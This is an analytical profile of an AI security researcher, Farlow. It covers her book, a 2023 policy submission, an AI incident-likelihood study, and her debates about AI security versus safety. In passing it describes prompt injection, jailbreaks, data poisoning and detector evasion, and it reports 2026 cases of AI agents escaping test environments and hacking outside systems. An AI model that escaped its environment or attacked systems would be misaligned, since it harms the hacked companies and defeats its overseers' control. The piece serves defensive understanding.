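### *Practical AI Security*

Farlow's book, her largest published work, has 392 pages and over 30 Python demonstrations that readers can run in a web browser. She wrote it for security practitioners who are new to AI and machine-learning engineers who are new to security. O'Reilly, which offers the book on its online learning platform, rates it as intermediate.

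The book has three parts. The first explains what AI is, how to work with models and what threatens them. The second has one chapter on attacks and one on defences. The third covers red teaming, the use of AI by attackers and defenders, safety, governance and the future of the field.

In the third chapter, which No Starch Press offers as a free sample, she teaches threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. She draws the system's parts and the data moving between them, then marks the boundaries where trust changes. She gives a user's browser low trust, the interface that receives requests medium trust, and the database and model behind it high trust. She then looks for weak points in the diagram and labels each one with a risk from OWASP's lists. If engineers train a model on unchecked outside data, for example, an attacker could poison it by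 planting misleading examples.

Published reviews of the book are scarce. The only substantial independent one is by Joe Lopes, who works in a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. In *Review: Practical AI Security* (2026), he called the first three chapters "great" and the threat modelling a "masterclass". He liked the use of real incidents and thought the disrupt, deceive, disclose scheme was worth using even for people who never read the book.

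His main complaint was about the middle of the book. He argued that because Farlow writes for two audiences, she spends pages on basics that one already knows and has no room to go deep for the other. He got almost nothing from her account of AI in security operations, though he admitted he had misread the book's scope there. He also noticed that the red-teaming chapter moves from small home-made models to OpenAI's GPT-4 without explanation.

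More seriously, Lopes found that nearly all the book's security advice is written for teams that train their own models. Many companies instead rent a model such as GPT or Claude, send it requests, and build an application around it. Lopes wanted to know how to filter such a model's inputs and outputs, and how to protect the store of company documents that a chatbot searches before it answers. He wrote that the book does not really cover any of this.

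The sample chapter mostly supports his view. The first of its two example systems looks like the case he wanted, since users reach the model only through an interface, but Farlow places the "model backend" inside the zone that the organisation controls and can trust. A company that rents its model doesn't control that backend. It can't inspect the training data or the model file, and the supplier may change the model's behaviour with an update. Farlow notes that a start-up building on GPT would face very different threats from those facing a large AI vendor, but neither of her two diagrams shows the start-up's position.

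Lopes goes too far if he means the book ignores these risks. The same chapter covers prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. It also describes how a breach at a document store supplier could spread to its customers, and recommends checking suppliers before and after buying. Her publisher also promises threat modelling for chatbots that search documents. So the book helps readers find weak points around a rented model, and Lopes's objection holds better for building the defences.

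The readers he thinks the book neglects are much like Mileva's potential customers. Farlow says these customers are often organisations that buy their AI from Microsoft and assume Microsoft will secure it. They do not train models, so advice on protecting a training pipeline is of little use to them. They need to know which parts of a purchased system they still have to defend, and how.

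## Her position on AI security, cyber security and AI safety

Farlow argues that attackers can exploit AI systems in ways that ordinary cyber security does not cover, that most organisations do not know this, and that the companies selling AI will not solve the problem for them.

Farlow uses data leaks to explain how AI differs from conventional software in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. A programmer can usually fix a bug in a hospital's website that exposes patient records. But when a model has memorised records from its training data, somebody may be able to extract them with the right questions, and no single line of code is at fault. She writes that the model's owner may have to retrain it, change its standing instructions or accept the risk.

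In an August 2024 podcast interview with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Farlow said that securing an AI product is ultimately the provider's job. But no rule obliged providers to do this, or to tell customers how secure their products were. This fits her later complaint about clients who leave everything to Microsoft, because customers who rely on a supplier can't know whether it has secured its product.

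Farlow says her background shaped these views. In the LessWrong post, she writes that she started about ten years ago as a data scientist in the Australian Department of Defence. In the podcast interview, she said she did that work at a consulting company, mostly on defence projects, which fits her job at Deloitte better. She also dates her acting role at ASD's AI Hub to 2023 in the post.

### The 2023 submission

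Farlow and Banfield made two recommendations while the Australian government was preparing its 2023–2030 cyber security strategy. The first was to invest in the people and tools needed to test, control and audit AI systems. They wanted researchers to adapt existing cyber security frameworks, companies to reward people who report flaws, and academics to have a way to pass discoveries to affected industries. The second was to write policy and law requiring AI systems to be secure. They suggested that the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of ASD, could manage the standards and any duty to report incidents.

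To support the second recommendation, Farlow and Banfield wrote that Microsoft led the way in building security into software, but that many of those efforts would not have lasted if regulation had not pushed smaller firms to follow. They also doubted that the AI red teams at Microsoft, Facebook and Google were enough, since no regulator oversees the teams and they might exist mainly to reassure the public. Other parts of the submission are overstated, such as the claim that attacks could have "catastrophic consequences" for every AI system in use, even though many of those systems do things like recommend films.

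The final strategy came out in November 2023 and covered AI among other emerging technologies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has since issued advice on AI, including *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024, taking on part of the role they proposed. This advice is voluntary, so it falls short of the second recommendation. No public evidence shows that their submission prompted the advice, and other governments were moving the same way. In 2024 Britain's technology department, DSIT, published *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*, a study of where AI systems are vulnerable from design to use.

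### Where the "over 90%" figure comes from

Farlow and Banfield cited *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) for their figure on AI adoption and their claim that few businesses knew about AI security. The study contains no adoption rate. Its researchers interviewed staff at 28 organisations and chose only ones with fairly mature investments in machine learning, so the study can't show how common AI is among businesses in general. The 90% figure probably comes from a different survey.

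The study supports the claim about awareness. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that answered the question did not secure their machine-learning systems. Most worked in fields such as banking, healthcare and cyber security, where people ought to be more careful than average. One organisation that rented its machine learning said it expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. But the sample was small and mostly American and European, and the interviews are more than six years old.

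MINT's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, a page about one of Farlow's later projects, repeats the 90% figure and claims that only 14% of those companies know about AI security or practise it. The page gives no source for either number. The 14% doesn't match the 2020 study, in which 18% had a working knowledge of the attacks and 12% secured their systems.

### The incident-likelihood study

Organisations often decide how much to spend on a risk by estimating how bad an incident would be and how likely it is. Farlow thought researchers had neglected the likelihood of AI incidents, and led a project to estimate it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, gave the project US$50,000. Sadhani was the researcher. The advisers were Seth Lazar, the philosopher who leads MINT, and Lynar, Farlow's doctoral supervisor.

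Farlow and Sadhani released an interim report and part of their incident database in December 2024, and discussed both in a podcast episode on the AI Security Likelihood Project. They announced the final report about six months later, in *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*. In December 2025 Farlow presented the findings at Black Hat MEA. According to her abstract, the team found 91 recorded AI security incidents, added more information about them and applied several statistical techniques. The abstract does not name the techniques or give a probability.

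Other counts are far larger. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An OECD monitor that gathers news reports automatically lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Most of these are not attacks on AI. MIT researchers use a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. It classifies about half as intentional, but the vast majority of entries involving malicious actors are frauds, scams and similar manipulation. In those cases somebody uses AI against a person, whereas Farlow's study covered attacks on AI.

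Even a perfect count of reports would not give a likelihood. That takes two more numbers, the number of AI systems exposed to attack and the share of incidents that anyone reports:

incidents per system per year = reported incidents per year ÷ (share reported × number of exposed systems)

As an illustration, suppose that all 91 incidents happened in one year. The values for exposure and reporting in this table are invented.

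| Share of incidents reported | 10,000 exposed systems | 1,000,000 exposed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| 1% | 91% | 0.91% |

The same 91 reports are compatible with a yearly rate of almost one incident per system and with one of about one per 5,500 systems. A company should probably switch its system off at the first rate but might reasonably ignore the risk at the second.

Nobody knows either missing number well. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and some never notice an attack. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded AI incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but companies were also using more AI, so the risk to each system may not have changed.

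Sadhani later gave an online talk about the project. The Meetup listing, *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*, describes the project as an investigation of whether existing cyber-risk models could be extended to AI. MINT describes it more ambitiously, as "quantifying the likelihood of AI incidents".

The reporting duty in the 2023 submission would do more to show how often AI systems are attacked than further searches of public databases would. If banks had to report every attack on their AI systems, a regulator that knew how many such systems they ran could calculate a rough rate. Until then, the 91 incidents mainly show what attackers have tried. Farlow's abstract mentions attackers who used poisoned data to get malware past detection systems, and others who hid malicious code in open-source models.

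### Is cyber security part of AI security?

Farlow's view of how AI security relates to cyber security has changed several times. In 2023 she and Banfield called AI security an extension of cyber security. A year later one of her podcast episodes was titled *Is AI Security a subset of Cyber Security*, and she told Palo Alto Networks that the two were different. At Black Hat MEA she offered the "hot take" that cyber security "will soon be a subset of AI security".

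She argued that AI is becoming part of critical infrastructure and cyber operations, and that existing security frameworks are not sufficient for it. If almost every computer system eventually contains a model, securing a system will require securing its model too. That would make AI security an essential part of cyber security, as she said in 2023, and not the other way round, because a stolen password is the same problem whether or not the computer behind it runs a model. The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) from the security company Sophos makes a similar point, that attackers who use AI still have to get into a network, move through it and take data out, although they do it faster.

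Farlow could defend her claim by using a broader definition of AI security. In her LessWrong post she distinguishes three meanings: protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to attack or defend computers, and stopping thieves from stealing the leading companies' models. If AI does most hacking and defence, the second meaning would cover much of cyber security. But she writes that most of her work falls under the first, and her claim fails under that definition.

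Her incident study can't settle the question, because a collection of AI incidents doesn't show how many security incidents don't involve AI. Researchers would need to take a random sample of all security incidents and work out how many only an AI-specific defence could have stopped. Her data-leak example shows that some such incidents exist, but even there ordinary access controls help, since a chatbot can't reveal a file it has no permission to open.

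The two fields overlap, but neither contains the other. By mid-2026 Farlow was again close to her 2023 position. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, another LessWrong post, she described many of AI's problems as familiar security problems in a new technological setting. The overlap creates a practical problem, which she had described to Palo Alto Networks. Executives assume that the IT team is dealing with AI risks, while the AI and security teams each assume that the other is, so nobody does.

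### What real attackers do

Like most research attacks on image classifiers, Farlow's DARs rely on gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that real attackers use much simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and found 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning".

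They also examined a commercial system that detects phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, by analysing images of web pages. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the system. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), none of which requires mathematics.

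Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out gradient attacks with certainty. Their sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

These findings undermine academic research more than they undermine Farlow's argument. She told Palo Alto Networks that most models are vulnerable to "basic kinds of attacks", and a blurred logo is a good example. Several of the real-world attacks she lists in her LessWrong post don't need gradients either. Prompt injection and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, can take just one well-chosen sentence.

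A harder objection is that many attacks on AI companies are ordinary break-ins. BridgeAI's *AI Security Webinar* (2025) quotes Caleb Sima's view that the real danger is "conventional security failures" at companies that work with AI. This description fits one of Farlow's own examples, malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These models run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Hiding code in a download is an old technique, and it works even if nobody asks the model a question.

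Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) lists 93 distinct threats to machine learning, 55 from academic papers and only 38 from records of real incidents. Sophos describes a criminal who used AI agents to develop more than 70 ways of evading detection, then deployed ransomware. The attacker made serious use of AI, but AI was not the target.

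*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes an incident form with questions about the attacker's intent and the security measures the attacker bypassed. Investigators could also ask whether the attack would still have worked if an ordinary program had replaced the model. If the answer were usually yes, most organisations would gain more from better passwords and faster software updates than from defences designed for AI.

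### Should security come before safety?

At Black Hat MEA, Farlow also argued that AI security, "not AI safety", should be the primary concern for security professionals. Her reasoning, as she had told Palo Alto Networks a year earlier, was that criminals and hostile states could already hack AI, while she thought the risk of a Terminator scenario any time soon was fairly low.

There is also a technical reason not to rely on safety work for security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a message that random noise may corrupt on its way to the receiver. The sender can add a checksum, a short value calculated from the message, so that the receiver notices the damage. This protects against accidents, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match.

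Events in 2026 made her ranking harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked outside systems, as Reuters reported in December, and the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists cases from July. For the companies that were hacked, this was an ordinary cyber attack except that an AI model carried it out. For the developers, it was a safety failure. Neither is AI security as Farlow defines it, but both are plainly matters for a security team.

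Her best reply is that security professionals already have skills needed to contain such a model. They know how to isolate networks, restrict passwords and spot unusual traffic. In both LessWrong posts she writes that "we cannot have safe AI without secure AI". That is a good reason for security professionals to work on safety, but not to put safety second. It also doesn't follow that secure AI is safe, because, as Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them.

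Whether her ranking makes sense depends on the organisation. A bank that rents a chatbot is much more likely to face prompt injection than an escaped model, so its security team should follow her advice, but it would be too risky for a laboratory that tests models capable of hacking to do the same. To check this, researchers would have to compare each kind of organisation's losses from incidents that involved an attacker with its losses from those that didn't, and nobody has collected that data.

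Farlow has since moved closer to the safety researchers' views. Her second post is about persuading more security professionals to work on AI safety, partly through regulation, because compliance rules give employers a reason to pay for training. She says people who take her course usually finish it alarmed about safety, though she admits this impression may be biased. LessWrong's automated filter rejected both posts under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so few of her intended readers may have seen them. The filter can make mistakes.

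In the first post she also worries that "AI security" increasingly means stopping China from stealing models from OpenAI or Anthropic. She compares this with the 1990s, when governments wanted back doors in encryption that criminals could have used too. She argues that if governments treat AI as a strategic asset, they may rush to deploy it and tolerate more risk. This fear is reasonable, but she separates theft too sharply from her own concerns. A thief with a copy of a model can study its internals and prepare white-box attacks on everyone who uses it.

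### Jobs, inequality and human judgement

Farlow told Pandagle in March 2026 that large companies adopting AI most often lack literacy, meaning an understanding of how the systems behave and where they fail. She sells training, so she has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the 2020 interviews with 28 organisations suggest the same.

When Pandagle asked which AI security threats would come next, she mentioned attacks on AI agents but said she worried more about AI's effects on society, such as job losses, growing inequality and too little support for people who have to change work. She called for serious discussion of universal basic income and of how to share AI's profits around the world. She also wanted mass training in human skills such as judgement and critical thinking. She did not propose an amount for the income or a way to fund it.

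Farlow raises similar concerns in her book. In the conclusion, she calls herself "an AI optimist at heart" but worries about security gaps, about people who will lose their jobs while others grow rich, and about governments using AI to drive nations apart. She admits that readers may wonder why she left safety until chapter 8, where she also notes that AI agents blur the line between intentional and unintentional threats.

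These concerns contradict "security first" if the phrase ranks dangers. An employer can replace staff with a chatbot without any hacker being involved, and she told Pandagle that neglecting the "social layer" would bring risks "far larger than model exploits". Treating this layer as part of AI security stretches the term well beyond her definition, which requires an adversary.

The claim works better as advice about who should work on which problems. Security professionals know how to stop attackers and have no special expertise in welfare or tax, so it makes sense for them to start with attacks on AI and leave basic income to others. This would also explain why safety comes late in a book for security practitioners. Escaped AI agents are an exception, because containing them is a safety problem that security professionals are well equipped to work on.
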